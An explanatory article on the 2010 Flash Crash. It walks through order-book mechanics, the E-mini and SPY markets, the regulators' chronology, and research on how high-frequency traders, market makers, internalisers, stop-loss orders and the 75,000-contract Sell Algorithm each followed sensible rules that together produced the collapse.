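# The 2010 Flash Crash: how sensible trading algorithms produced a collapse none of them could see

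## How did electronic stock markets work in May 2010?

The Flash Crash was a fall and recovery of US share and index-futures prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Prices dropped by more than 5% in a few minutes and regained most of that almost as quickly, and no news in those minutes explained either move. Computer programs did most of the trading, each following a rule that its owner had reason to choose. The puzzle is how these rules together could cause a collapse that hardly any of the owners wanted.

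The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the trading of shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the trading of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Twelve days after the crash, their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which describes how both markets worked.

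### Orders and the order book

An electronic exchange is essentially a computer that keeps a list of unaccepted offers to buy and sell, called the order book, and applies a few rules to it. The computer ranks the offers by price, and those at the same price by time of arrival. The highest price a waiting buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a waiting seller will take is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

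For example, a share might have a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.01 when somebody sends an order to sell 4,000 shares at once, at whatever price is available. The table shows the five best price levels on the buying side and what the order does to them.

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Filled by the 4,000-share order | Shares still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| $19.99 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
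| $19.98 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| $19.95 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| $19.90 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 |

The last of the 4,000 shares sells at $19.90, which becomes the market price. The seller has received about $19.97 a share on average, so selling quickly has cost them little. But the price everyone sees has fallen by half a per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

This seller used a market order, which trades immediately at the best prices in the book, however bad they are. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. With a limit of $19.98, the same seller would have sold 2,500 shares, and the other 1,500 would have waited in the book as an offer to sell. Every entry in the table is a limit order that a buyer placed earlier. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro (2010), explained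 that a market order to sell is almost sure to trade but has no minimum price, while a limit order has a minimum price but may never trade.

A stop-loss order stays inactive until the price reaches a trigger its owner has chosen. In the share market of 2010, the common kind then became a market order. Suppose another investor holds 3,000 of the imaginary shares and has set a stop-loss at $19.92. The trade at $19.90 triggers it. The order sells 2,000 shares to the remaining buyers at $19.90 and the other 1,000 to buyers at lower prices, and those lower prices may trigger the next investor's stop-loss. When there are plenty of buyers, a stop-loss order gets its owner out before a small loss becomes a large one. In a fast fall, it can sell at a price its owner would never have accepted.

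Some exchanges limited the damage. BATS, then one of the larger share exchanges, cancelled any part of a market order that would trade more than 50 cents or 5% (whichever was greater) away from the best price when the order arrived. A market order to sell the $20 share, for example, could not trade below $19.00. The rule gave less protection if the good bids had already gone when the order arrived, because the exchange then measured the 5% from a price that was already bad.

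### Liquidity, depth and volume

Liquidity is the ease of trading a large amount quickly without moving the price much. Nobody can observe it directly, so the CFTC and SEC staff used several indicators, including the spread, trading volume, and depth, which is the quantity waiting in the book at or near the current price. The imaginary share has a depth of 6,000 on the buying side across all five levels. If the buyers cancelled four fifths of each entry, 1,200 would remain. The same 4,000-share order would then push the price down much further, running through all five levels with 2,800 shares still to sell.

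Heavy trading is usually a sign of a liquid market, but volume can rise without any increase in depth, the amount available to trade next. If ten traders pass one contract from hand to hand, they add ten to the volume without adding any depth. Between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. on 6 May, volume in the main index future was about ten times its average for that half hour, yet by the regulators' measurements depth fell and spreads widened during the same period. A program or person judging liquidity by volume would have wrongly concluded that it had increased.

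### The E-mini and SPY

That future was the E-mini, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launched in 1997. It is a contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and its value is $50 times the index. With the index near 1,100, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares. The two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. A fund that holds a broad portfolio and fears a fall can sell E-minis instead of selling shares in hundreds of companies, and a speculator can bet on the whole market with one order. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the E-mini as the US share-index product with the highest dollar volume, and cites Joel Hasbrouck's finding that it contributed more than any other such product to setting the level of the US stock market. In April 2010 about 2.1 million contracts changed hands on an average day, and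 the typical trade was around six contracts.

SPY is an exchange-traded fund, meaning that its own shares trade on the stock exchanges all day like a company's. It holds the shares in the S&P 500, and one SPY share is worth roughly a tenth of the index, which was about $110 in May 2010. Its price stays close to the value of its holdings because certain large firms can exchange big blocks of SPY shares with the fund for the underlying company shares, or the reverse, whenever one is cheaper than the other.

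SPY and the E-mini are two ways of owning nearly the same thing, in two different markets under two different regulators. Cross-market arbitrage keeps their prices together. Suppose heavy selling pushes the E-mini down to 1,095 while SPY still trades at $110.00, which corresponds to an index of 1,100. An arbitrage program buys one E-mini, at a value of $54,750, and sells 500 SPY shares for $55,000. When the two prices meet again, the program closes both positions and makes $250 before costs, interest and dividends. The profit is the same whether they meet at 1,100 or at 1,000. Real gaps are much smaller and close in fractions of a second.

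This arbitrage is useful because without it an investor might pay different prices for the same basket of companies depending on where the order went. It also spreads selling from one market to the other. The program in the example buys an E-mini, which relieves the pressure there, and sells SPY, or the individual shares in the index, to people who had no dealings with the futures market. Schapiro pointed out that share prices normally follow futures prices for this reason, but that the sequence proves little about causes. A trader alarmed by something in an individual share might well have sold the E-mini first.

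### One venue for futures, many for shares

All E-mini trading takes place on a single electronic system, the CME's Globex. In 2010 every participant could see the quantities waiting at the ten nearest price levels on each side of the book, but not who had placed the orders. The exchange accepted no single order above 2,000 contracts (about $110 million). Its stop-loss orders, once triggered, became limit orders with a floor at most 12 index points (about 1%) below the trigger. These rules made the E-mini better protected than most shares against a single order trading at far lower prices because the book was empty.

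The exchange had an automatic pause, called Stop Logic, to guard against the order book running empty. It halted E-mini trading for five seconds when a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the price more than six points. This gave new orders time to arrive, but nobody had to send any. A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the difference between the two prices, and nobody was obliged to do this in the E-mini. The CME had agreements that gave market makers in several smaller index contracts incentives to keep quoting within a set spread, but it had none for the E-mini S&P 500. The few traders who filled the role did so voluntarily, and they or their programs could stop at any time. Many were high-frequency firms with very fast programs that hold small positions at any moment. CFTC and SEC staff identified six accounts that traded heavily on both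 sides and ended the quarter of an hour from 2:30 p.m. with positions close to those they had started with. There were 4,579 accounts active in the half hour, and these six were party to about half of all the buying and selling in its first few minutes.

Share trading, by contrast, was split among many venues. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1% of trading in the companies listed on it; by 2009 it handled 25.1%. By September 2009 Nasdaq had the largest portion of all US share trading, at 19.4%. Trading also took place on other exchanges, smaller electronic venues, and some 32 "dark pools", where investors trade without displaying their orders. More than 200 brokers and dealers, called internalisers, filled another 17.5% of the total in-house. When a small investor told an online broker to sell 100 shares at the market price, the broker usually passed the order to an internaliser,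 which bought the shares itself. Among eight large retail brokers whose disclosures the regulators reviewed, nearly all customers' market orders went this way. An internaliser that does not want the shares can send the order on to an exchange, and the public order books then have to absorb selling that does not normally reach them.

Under SEC rules from 2005, a venue generally could not carry out a trade at a worse price than one that another venue was displaying and could honour immediately, so orders tended to go to the best price wherever it was. The exceptions mattered when markets were under strain. An exchange that repeatedly got no answer from another within one second could declare "self-help" and ignore the other's prices. The NYSE also slowed trading in a share whose price moved too far too fast, and while it did so, other venues could ignore its bids and trade at lower prices.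 In May 2010 regulators had not settled whether this slowdown calmed prices or merely sent sellers to venues with fewer orders.

The share market also had no central limit order book, so nobody could look at all its orders in one place. CME Group, the owner of the E-mini's exchange, noted that this prevented a direct comparison of depth between shares and the future. The public data feeds carried only the best bid and ask from each venue, and most orders were at less competitive prices.

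Share exchanges had registered market makers with a formal duty to quote both a buying and a selling price throughout the day. An older rule had required those prices to be reasonably related to the market, but exchanges had asked for its removal, arguing that competition and automation made it unnecessary. On several exchanges, a market maker who wanted to stop buying could therefore stay within the rules by posting a stub quote, such as a bid of one cent for a $40 share. Nobody expected a trade at that price, but a market order to sell takes the best bid available, and once every serious bid had gone, that could be one cent. The NYSE asked more of its own designated market makers, who had to match the best price in the country for a certain part of the day. Where stub quotes were allowed, the duty to quote could give shares almost no more support in a crisis than the E-mini had, where nobody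 was required to quote at all.

### What makes a trading rule locally rational

A trading rule is locally rational if it serves its owner's aim well, given the data available to the program and how other traders ordinarily behave. For example, a market maker's program might stop buying once it holds 3,000 contracts, because its owner wants to earn the spread without making a large bet on the index. The program has data on prices, the visible part of the order book and its own holdings, but not on how close other market makers are to their own limits. On an ordinary day, another trader takes over the buying within a second or so, and the limit does not disrupt the market. A program that sells at a hundredth of the intended price because of a misplaced decimal point is not locally rational, since it does not serve its owner's aim.

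Such a rule can still do harm. Schapiro told Congress that the firms that pulled out as prices fell on 6 May "may have acted appropriately under current rules", because their risk models may have indicated that the market was too dangerous. In the same testimony, she also put the temporary absence of professional buyers first among her concerns about the shares that fell furthest.

The definition also doesn't require a rule to be designed well enough to hold up in unusual conditions. A stop-loss market order works well for a small investor on nearly every day of the year, but it sets no minimum sale price, a defect that shows only when buyers are scarce. Schapiro suspected that professionals' programs had a similar weakness. Their developers typically looked for profitable patterns in past trading, and might have a program shut down when events no longer fitted those patterns. That is prudent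 for the owner, but it means the program is most likely to be not trading when the market most needs it.

The largest gap is between what is rational for each trader and what is rational for all of them together. Inferring the second from the first is the fallacy of composition, the mistake of supposing that whatever is true of each part must be true of the whole. Suppose that ten investors each own 500 of the imaginary shares and nobody has sold yet. Each sees in the book that buyers want 500 shares at $20.00 and correctly concludes, "I can sell at $20.00." But if all ten sell in the same second, one gets $20.00 and the last gets $19.90. If four fifths of the bids have been withdrawn, only two of the ten can sell all their shares within the five price levels. Each investor was relying on the other nine not to sell at that moment, as they ordinarily wouldn't.

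## What happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010?

The two regulators' staffs published their full chronology on 30 September 2010 in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the second document in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They divided the crash into two liquidity crises, periods with too few buyers for the amount on sale. The first was in index products, especially the E-mini and SPY, and was at its worst just after 2:45 p.m. The second was in individual shares and funds, and did most of its damage while the index was recovering. All times are Eastern.

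### A nervous morning

Investors were worried that the Greek government might fail to repay its debts. At a press conference that began at 8:30 a.m., the European Central Bank did not address whether it might buy Greek government bonds. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of those bonds against default rose to about $938,000, from $844,000 the day before. The prices of gold and US government bonds rose, and shortly after 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen.

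By 2:00 the E-mini had lost 1.3% since the stock market opened, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost 1.5%. CFTC and SEC staff described the day up to about 2:40 as "a significant, but not extraordinary, down day", but there were signs of strain. By 2:30 the VIX, which measures the movement in the S&P 500 that option prices imply for the next 30 days, was 22.5% above its opening level. The NYSE slowed trading for more than a second in over 200 shares between 2:00 and 2:30, and in about 1,000 over the next half hour. According to the September report, the volume of standing buy orders in the E-mini had also fallen to less than half its early-morning level by 2:30, before the day's most famous order reached the market.

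### The E-mini runs out of buyers

At 2:32 p.m. a large asset manager started a program, which the CFTC and SEC staffs called the Sell Algorithm, to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. CME Group (2010) described the sale as a genuine hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio. It objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

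For the first few minutes the market fell without collapsing. At 2:40 the E-mini was at 1,113, about 30 points below its level at 2:00. Between 2:41 and 2:44 it dropped by about 3%. According to the summary of the staffs' findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, SPY fell by the same amount in those three minutes because arbitrage traders were buying the future and selling shares against it.

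Other large accounts were selling at the same time as the Sell Algorithm. From 2:30 to 2:45, the ten largest net sellers sold 72,186 more contracts than they bought. The Sell Algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, so roughly half of that net selling came from other accounts. The ten largest net buyers took only 51,526 contracts, which left smaller accounts and short-term traders to absorb the remaining 20,000 or so. Some of the most active accounts stopped trading altogether between 2:42 and 2:45.

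From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders (HFTs) traded more than 27,000 contracts, or nearly 2,000 a second. They were buying contracts and selling them almost at once, largely to one another, which the staffs called a "hot potato" effect. As a group, they bought only about 200 more contracts from other traders than they sold to them.

At 2:45:27 several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts within half a second, and the E-mini fell 12.75 points, more than a fifth of the 57 points it lost after 2:40. The spread, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. Anyone who bought a contract and immediately sold it would have lost $325 instead of the usual $12.50. By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

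At 2:45:28 the CME's Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds, with the price at 1,056. When trading resumed, the first 1,753 contracts traded at 1,056.75, and the price began to rise.

### The recovery

The E-mini rose about as steeply as it had fallen. It passed its 2:40 level within eight minutes of the pause, and by 3:08 it was close to its level before the fall. The table compares the E-mini with the Dow.

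| Time | E-mini | Change from previous close | Dow | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous close | 1,164 | | 10,868 | |
| 2:00 p.m. | 1,143 | −1.8% | 10,712 | −1.4% |
| Lowest point | 1,056 | −9.3% | 9,873 | −9.2% |
| 2:50 p.m. | 1,096 | −5.8% | 10,232 | −5.9% |
| 6 May close | 1,122.5 | −3.6% | 10,520 | −3.2% |

Prices recovered even though the selling continued. At 2:45 the Sell Algorithm still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts left, and it sold them by about 2:51. It sold more contracts in those six minutes of mostly rising prices than in the previous thirteen minutes of falling ones. Other traders were also selling heavily. From 2:46 to 3:00, the ten largest net sellers sold 67,544 more contracts than they bought, almost as many as in the previous fifteen minutes. Enough buyers had come back to take what the large sellers were still selling.

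### The second crisis, in individual shares

All 30 stocks in the Dow reached their lowest prices after the E-mini did. Walmart reached its low first, at 2:45:29, and Kraft last, at 2:47:59. Most shares fell about as far as the index. About 86% of all US-listed securities never traded 10% or more below their 2:40 price. IBM, for example, lost 7% before it began to recover.

Procter & Gamble fell much further, from above $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, and was back above $60 roughly a minute later. Early reports blamed the entire crash on a mistaken giant order in its shares. CFTC and SEC staff rejected that explanation because the shares did not begin to plunge until 2:44, about four minutes after the indexes. They also found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism elsewhere, though in May they could not completely rule these out.

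The buying side of the order book emptied for some shares and funds. Many professional firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move, and internalisers were passing customers' orders on to the exchanges. But the ten largest suppliers of liquidity on each exchange, as a group, still supplied more than they took, and their trading increased after 2:40. Some of them may have withdrawn, since these figures are combined, and the figures don't show the prices at which the remaining firms were willing to buy.

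A share could lose its serious bids within seconds. Accenture, a consulting company, had traded at $41.78 at 2:00, and its best bid was still about $30 at 2:47:47. Seven seconds later the best bid was a stub quote of one cent, and sellers' market orders traded against it. Within a single second, some Accenture shares sold for a cent and others for more than $30. The price was back to normal seconds afterwards.

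Exchange-traded funds were affected more than the shares of individual companies. The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, which holds shares across the whole US market, followed the index down and most of the way back up. Then, just before 2:55, the bids for it disappeared, and at 2:55:32 it traded at 15 cents, even though most of the shares it held were rising. An hour and a half earlier or later, nobody would have sold it for much less than $55.

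A shortage of sellers could produce equally absurd prices. At 2:57:08 somebody paid $99,999.9999 a share for stock in the auction house Sotheby's, which had been trading at a little over $30. That price was presumably a stub quote too, this time on the selling side. Reasonable offers were still on display at that moment, which suggests that a buy order had used them up and reached the stub quote deeper in the book.

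### The cancelled trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00, about two billion shares changed hands for a total of $56.7 billion, nearly all at prices within 10% of the 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40.

This removed 20,761 trades in 326 securities, 227 of them exchange-traded funds. Buyers had paid too little in 17,201 of these trades and too much in the other 3,560. More than 7,400 were at prices below five cents. The shares involved would have been worth $212 million at 2:40 prices. Only 300 of the trades took place before 2:45, while 11,446 took place in the next five minutes, when the E-mini was already rising. None took place on the NYSE, probably because of its slowdowns. But the slowdowns could not have prevented most of the bad trades, since the NYSE did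 not trade 83% of the affected securities.

The 60% threshold for cancelling trades was unusually high. When a mistake affects only one or a few stocks, the exchanges normally use a threshold of 10% to 20%. If a share had traded at $40 at 2:40, an investor whose stop-loss order sold it for one cent got it back, but an investor whose order sold it at $17 lost more than half its value, because that sale stood. In the twenty minutes after 2:40, about 87,000 trades took place at prices between 10% and 60% below the reference price and were not cancelled. These included sales of Procter & Gamble at $39.37.

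Many of the sellers who benefited from the cancellations had sold short, meaning they had sold borrowed shares that they would have to buy back later. Short sales made up about 70% of the trades at five cents or less between 2:45 and 2:50, and 90% in the next five minutes. Without the cancellations, someone who had sold a borrowed $40 share for a cent would have faced a loss of nearly $40.

A cancellation could turn a buyer's profit into a loss. For example, a firm might have bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15, when hardly anybody else was bidding, and resold them a minute later at $38 for an apparent profit of $23,000. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase, which was 62.5% below the reference price, but not the resale, which was only 5% below, the firm would owe 1,000 shares it no longer had. Buying them at $40 would cost $40,000, which is $2,000 more than the firm received from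 the resale.

A firm deciding whether to buy at 2:47 could not know what threshold the exchanges would later set for cancelling trades. If it expected the usual 10% or 20%, a bid low enough to justify the risk might also lead to a trade that the exchange would cancel. In interviews for the September report, many traders complained about the 60% threshold and how opaquely the exchanges and FINRA had applied it. The staffs concluded that such uncertainty can make traders less willing to provide liquidity. On 6 May it most affected those willing to buy shares that everyone else was selling.

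## What was each trading program doing, and was its rule sensible?

Researchers know more about who traded the E-mini than about who traded shares, because one exchange handled every E-mini trade and recorded the account on each side. Kirilenko and three colleagues, who all worked for the CFTC at some point, studied these records for 3 to 6 May 2010. The records gave the price and size of every trade, its time to the second, and which side had accepted an order already waiting in the order book. They did not include orders that never traded or the programs' code, so the researchers had to infer each account's strategy from its trades.

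### Sorting 15,000 accounts

A total of 15,422 accounts traded the E-mini on 6 May between the opening of the stock market and 4:15 p.m. To find the middlemen among them, the economists looked for accounts that traded a lot but kept small positions on the three days before the crash. An account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. Its position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5% of the contracts it had traded, and its minute-by-minute position typically had to stay within 0.5% of that volume from its closing position. An account trading 10,000 contracts a day would, on average, end within 500 contracts of where it began, and would usually stay within about 50 contracts of its closing position.

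An account that qualified kept its label on 6 May, whatever it did that day. Otherwise, a middleman that built up a huge position during the crash would have dropped out of the group, and the group would have looked steady only because the method had excluded the accounts that weren't steady.

The economists called the 16 middlemen with the most trades HFTs, and the others market makers. An HFT traded about 30 times as often as a typical market maker. The economists re-sorted all the remaining accounts each day.

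| Category | Definition | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFTs | The 16 busiest middlemen | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | The other middlemen | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of own volume | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of own volume | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
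| Opportunistic traders | All others trading ten contracts or more | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Fewer than ten contracts | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the group of HFTs does not seem to depend on them much. In a December 2010 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues used different cut-offs and also found 16 HFTs.

### High-frequency traders and their inventory limits

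High-frequency traders earn very small amounts on a very large number of trades. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (Lehalle, 2013) describes how they supply liquidity. A program offers to buy and sell when its statistical models give a low probability of a price move, and it can cancel those offers very quickly to limit its risk.

An inventory limit keeps this business from becoming a bet on the index. A firm that holds 1,000 contracts loses $50,000 when the E-mini falls by one point, and it has to buy and resell 4,000 contracts at a quarter-point spread to earn that back. Economic theory suggests that sensible firms will set limits too tight for a rare shock. In a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, market makers choose to carry too little risk to absorb a sudden large sale because being in the market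 continuously is costly.

The E-mini records fit this. The 16 HFTs together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the Sell Algorithm alone had 75,000 to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in their 2010 draft that the HFTs could not have prevented the fall without dramatically changing their strategies. The HFTs bought early in the fall and then, shortly before the trading pause, sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, while the price dropped further.

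### Did the middlemen change their behaviour?

To find out, Kirilenko and colleagues first estimated how each group's holdings normally moved with the price, second by second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δyₜ is the change in that number since the previous second, and Δpₜ is the change in price, measured in ticks of a quarter of a point. The last term, εₜ, is the part of Δyₜ that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β₀ is the number of contracts the group typically adds in a second when the price rises by one tick, and β₁ to β₂₀ measure its response to price changes up to 20 seconds old. A negative δ means the group tends to move its position back towards zero.

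On 3 to 5 May, δ was negative for both groups, as one would expect of middlemen. β₀ was about +32 for the HFTs, which bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and about −14 for the market makers, which bought as the price fell. These average tendencies are weak, since the equation explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in either group's trading. It also cannot separate the effect of prices on trading from the effect of trading on prices.

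The economists then added 6 May and let every coefficient take a different value during the fall (2:32:00 to 2:45:28) and during the recovery (2:45:33 to 3:08:00). The table converts their estimates of β₀ into the group's typical net trade during a second in which the price drops one tick.

| | Outside the crash | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFTs | Sell 31 contracts | Sell 33 contracts | Buy 9 contracts |
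| Market makers | Buy 15 contracts | Buy 1 contract | Buy 1 contract |

For the HFTs, the difference between the first two columns is far too small to be statistically significant. Of about two dozen coefficients, only one changed significantly during the fall, and chance alone would produce about that many. A joint test showed no significant change. The HFTs did change their trading once the price turned, when they began selling as it rose.

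The finding of no significant change does not rule out a change. The fall lasted less than fourteen minutes, so the estimates for it are imprecise, and a shift of about a dozen contracts per tick in either direction could have gone undetected. The figures also describe the group as a whole, so some HFTs may have stopped trading while others traded more.

The market makers' behavior clearly changed. They now bought almost nothing in the same second as a price drop, and one second later they typically sold about 11 contracts for each tick of the drop. They then bought some contracts over the next several seconds. Because these changes roughly cancel out, Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that the market makers' usual response had been delayed. Even so, the market makers kept the contracts they had bought early in the decline until after the trading pause.

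### Quote sniping

A textbook market maker buys when others are selling, so its holdings should rise as the price falls. The HFTs' holdings instead fell as the price fell, both before and during the crash. One explanation is quote sniping, in which a fast trader accepts an outdated offer before its owner can cancel it.

Suppose the best bid for the E-mini is 1,100.00, buyers want 100 contracts at that price, and SPY has just fallen. The bid is now too high. A fast program sells 100 contracts to the waiting buyers, which uses up the demand at 1,100.00, and the best bid becomes 1,099.75. The program places its own bid there and buys 100 contracts back from the next sellers. It has made a quarter of a point on each contract, or $1,250 in all, which is the amount the slower buyers overpaid.

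Kirilenko and colleagues looked for this pattern in the last 100 contracts traded before each drop in the best bid and the first 100 traded after it. On the three days before the crash, HFTs did 34% of all the selling to waiting buyers. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts at the old price but only 15% for the first 100 at the new one. They also bought more through bids of their own after the price fell, taking 38% of the contracts just after a drop, compared with 27% just before. When prices rose, the pattern was nearly the same with buying and selling reversed. On 6 May the pattern was weaker but still present, with HFTs doing 26% of all the selling to waiting buyers, 39% just before a drop and 15% just after.

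Prices also tended to move in the HFTs' favor after they traded. On 3 to 5 May, when the group bought more than it sold in one second, the price was 17% of a tick higher a second later and 15% of a tick higher after 20 seconds. That is only about $2 a contract, but on 6 May the group traded about 1.46 million contracts. Their own continued buying does not explain the price rise, since purchases in one second did not predict purchases in the next.

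We can't tell from the records whether the HFTs had better information or just reacted faster to other traders' orders. Both would count as sniping, and in either case the rule was sensible for the firm using it. The inventory limits were also sensible for each firm, and they kept the group's holdings small while the E-mini lost more than 5%.

The market makers' rule was also sensible, because they had good reason to hesitate in a fast fall. Buying as the price falls is profitable when a burst of selling is temporary, since the market maker can resell at a gain once the price recovers. But it loses money if the price keeps falling, and quote sniping adds to the loss because a slow trader's bids are most likely to be accepted just before they become too high.

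### Cross-market arbitrageurs

An arbitrage program profits when the gap between two prices closes, whichever way the market goes, so it can hold a much larger position than an HFT can. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more E-minis than fundamental buyers bought, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that opportunistic traders bought most of the difference. Many were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

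The trade is safe only if both halves go through. A program that has bought E-minis but cannot sell the matching shares loses money if the market keeps falling. The gap between the two prices also has to cover the cost of trading. Just before the pause, when the E-mini's spread reached 6.5 points, a program could buy at a price that looked five points too low and still lose money by selling straight back. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that the normal relation between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down in the crash. If arbitrageurs held back once the profit was no longer assured, that was as sensible as their earlier buying.

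### Programs that paused

The share-trading programs that paused on 6 May did so after a large price move or because the incoming data looked wrong. According to the regulators' September report, firms worried that they were reaching their limits for risk or daily losses, that the prices might be errors, and that exchanges might later cancel some trades. Some also doubted that their computers could handle the volume, and others feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

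Pausing is a sensible rule for a single firm because it costs little compared with the loss it can prevent. A program that earns one cent a share on 100,000 shares a minute gives up $1,000 for each minute it is idle. If it holds 10,000 shares at $40 and the price falls by 10%, it loses $40,000. Firms also had reason to doubt their data. Lehalle points out that most participants relied on the combined public price feed, and so could not tell that trading had frozen on some venues. A pause lets a person check whether a strange price is real, so a program that cannot judge this itself has good reason to stop.

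### Internalisers

An internaliser normally buys shares from some small investors, sells to others, and keeps the spread. The orders are small and come from both buyers and sellers, and the customers seldom know anything about the share that the firm does not. When sell orders far outnumber buy orders in a falling market, the firm accumulates shares that are losing value. Its rule lets it send the sell orders to the exchanges instead of filling them itself.

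Many internalisers did so on 6 May. WatersTechnology's *CFTC-SEC Proposals Restrict Internalization* quotes a complaint by Sal Arnuk, co-founder of the trading firm Themis Trading, that they "flooded the public" market with all the orders they would normally have filled themselves. Lehalle adds that they began to hedge their existing positions, which put further pressure on prices. Arnuk objects to the harm to everyone else, which is no reason to think the rule failed the internalisers, since their own exposure fell with every order they passed on.

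### Stop-loss orders

A stop-loss order is triggered when the last traded price reaches a set level, regardless of how many buyers are waiting or whether that trade was an anomaly. This seldom matters when buyers are bidding close to the trigger price, but on 6 May falling prices triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders after the serious bids had gone.

Safer versions of the stop-loss order existed. *Effective Trade Execution* (Cesari, Marzo and Zagaglia, 2012) describes stop orders that turn into market orders with a price limit attached. But the limit can prevent a sale the investor wants. If an investor sets a trigger of $36 and a floor of $34, and bad news sends the share straight from $37 to $32, the order does not trade, and the investor still owns the share if it goes on to $25. An investor whose priority is to get out may reasonably do without a floor. The plain stop-loss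 order is locally rational, but barely, because a very low floor, say at half the trigger price, would have made almost no difference on an ordinary day and would have ruled out a sale at one cent.

### The Sell Algorithm

The fund that started the Sell Algorithm wanted to reduce its exposure to falling share prices. If a fund in this position sells too fast, its own orders push the price down, and if it sells too slowly, the market may fall before it has finished. Cesari and colleagues describe several standard ways to spread out a large order. A program can trade a fixed amount every few minutes, but others soon notice the pattern and can exploit it. It can follow the market's usual volume over the day, but this works badly when that day's volume is unusual. Or it can trade a fixed percentage of the actual volume, speeding up when the market is busy and slowing down when it is quiet, but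 then the owner cannot know when the order will be complete.

The Sell Algorithm used the third method. It targeted 9% of the previous minute's volume, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the September report. To make up 9% of the total, a program has to trade 9/91 of what everyone else trades. If the others trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, it sells 989.

From 3 to 5 May, an average of about 5,900 contracts traded each minute. At that pace, a program selling 9% of volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and take about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000. On 6 May, volume was so much heavier that the program took only about twenty minutes. Even so, CME Group calculated that the program made less than 5% of sales, well short of 9%, in the three and a half minutes before the low. The one-minute delay may explain this, because when volume doubles from one minute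 to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the later minute's.

Accounts differ on how the program placed its orders. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program never sent an order that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's trading, found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

In *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press article, Daly names the fund company as Waddell & Reed and accuses it of carelessness for trying to sell 75,000 contracts in twenty minutes with an "unsophisticated volume-driven algorithm". The twenty minutes resulted from the algorithm's rule, not from an instruction, but that is a weak defence because nobody had limited the selling speed.

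The fund company's own history is stronger evidence against the rule. In the twelve months before the crash, there had been only two single-day sales of this size or larger in the E-mini, and the same company had made one of them. For that sale, according to the September report, it combined manual orders with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

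Defenders of the program say that selling a fixed share of volume is an ordinary way to limit price impact. Lehalle, who was head of quantitative research at a broker, writes that 9% is "not uncommon" and that instructions to follow 20% are usual. CME Group called the sale legitimate and consistent with market practice, and noted that other traders did not know its total size. A CME Group speech described the sale as hundreds of smaller orders. Both sources had some interest in the matter, since brokers sell such programs and CME Group owns the exchange. Still, nobody seems to have shown that 9% was high by the standards of the time.

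Selling at a normal share of market volume can still be dangerous. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulated a market with one large seller and counted a crash whenever the price fell by more than 5% within five minutes. Whether this happened depended critically on the seller's maximum share of volume, and also on how often it placed orders. The study assumes the real seller used market orders, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that only half of the seller's orders were market orders, so the results may exaggerate the risk.

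The defence covers the 9% target but not the lack of any other limit. Cesari and colleagues report that programs of this kind often have a price limit and a maximum trade size, and that some versions sell less when the price is under strain. They were writing two years after the crash, which may have made such safeguards more common, but the fund company had already taken price and time into account in an earlier sale.

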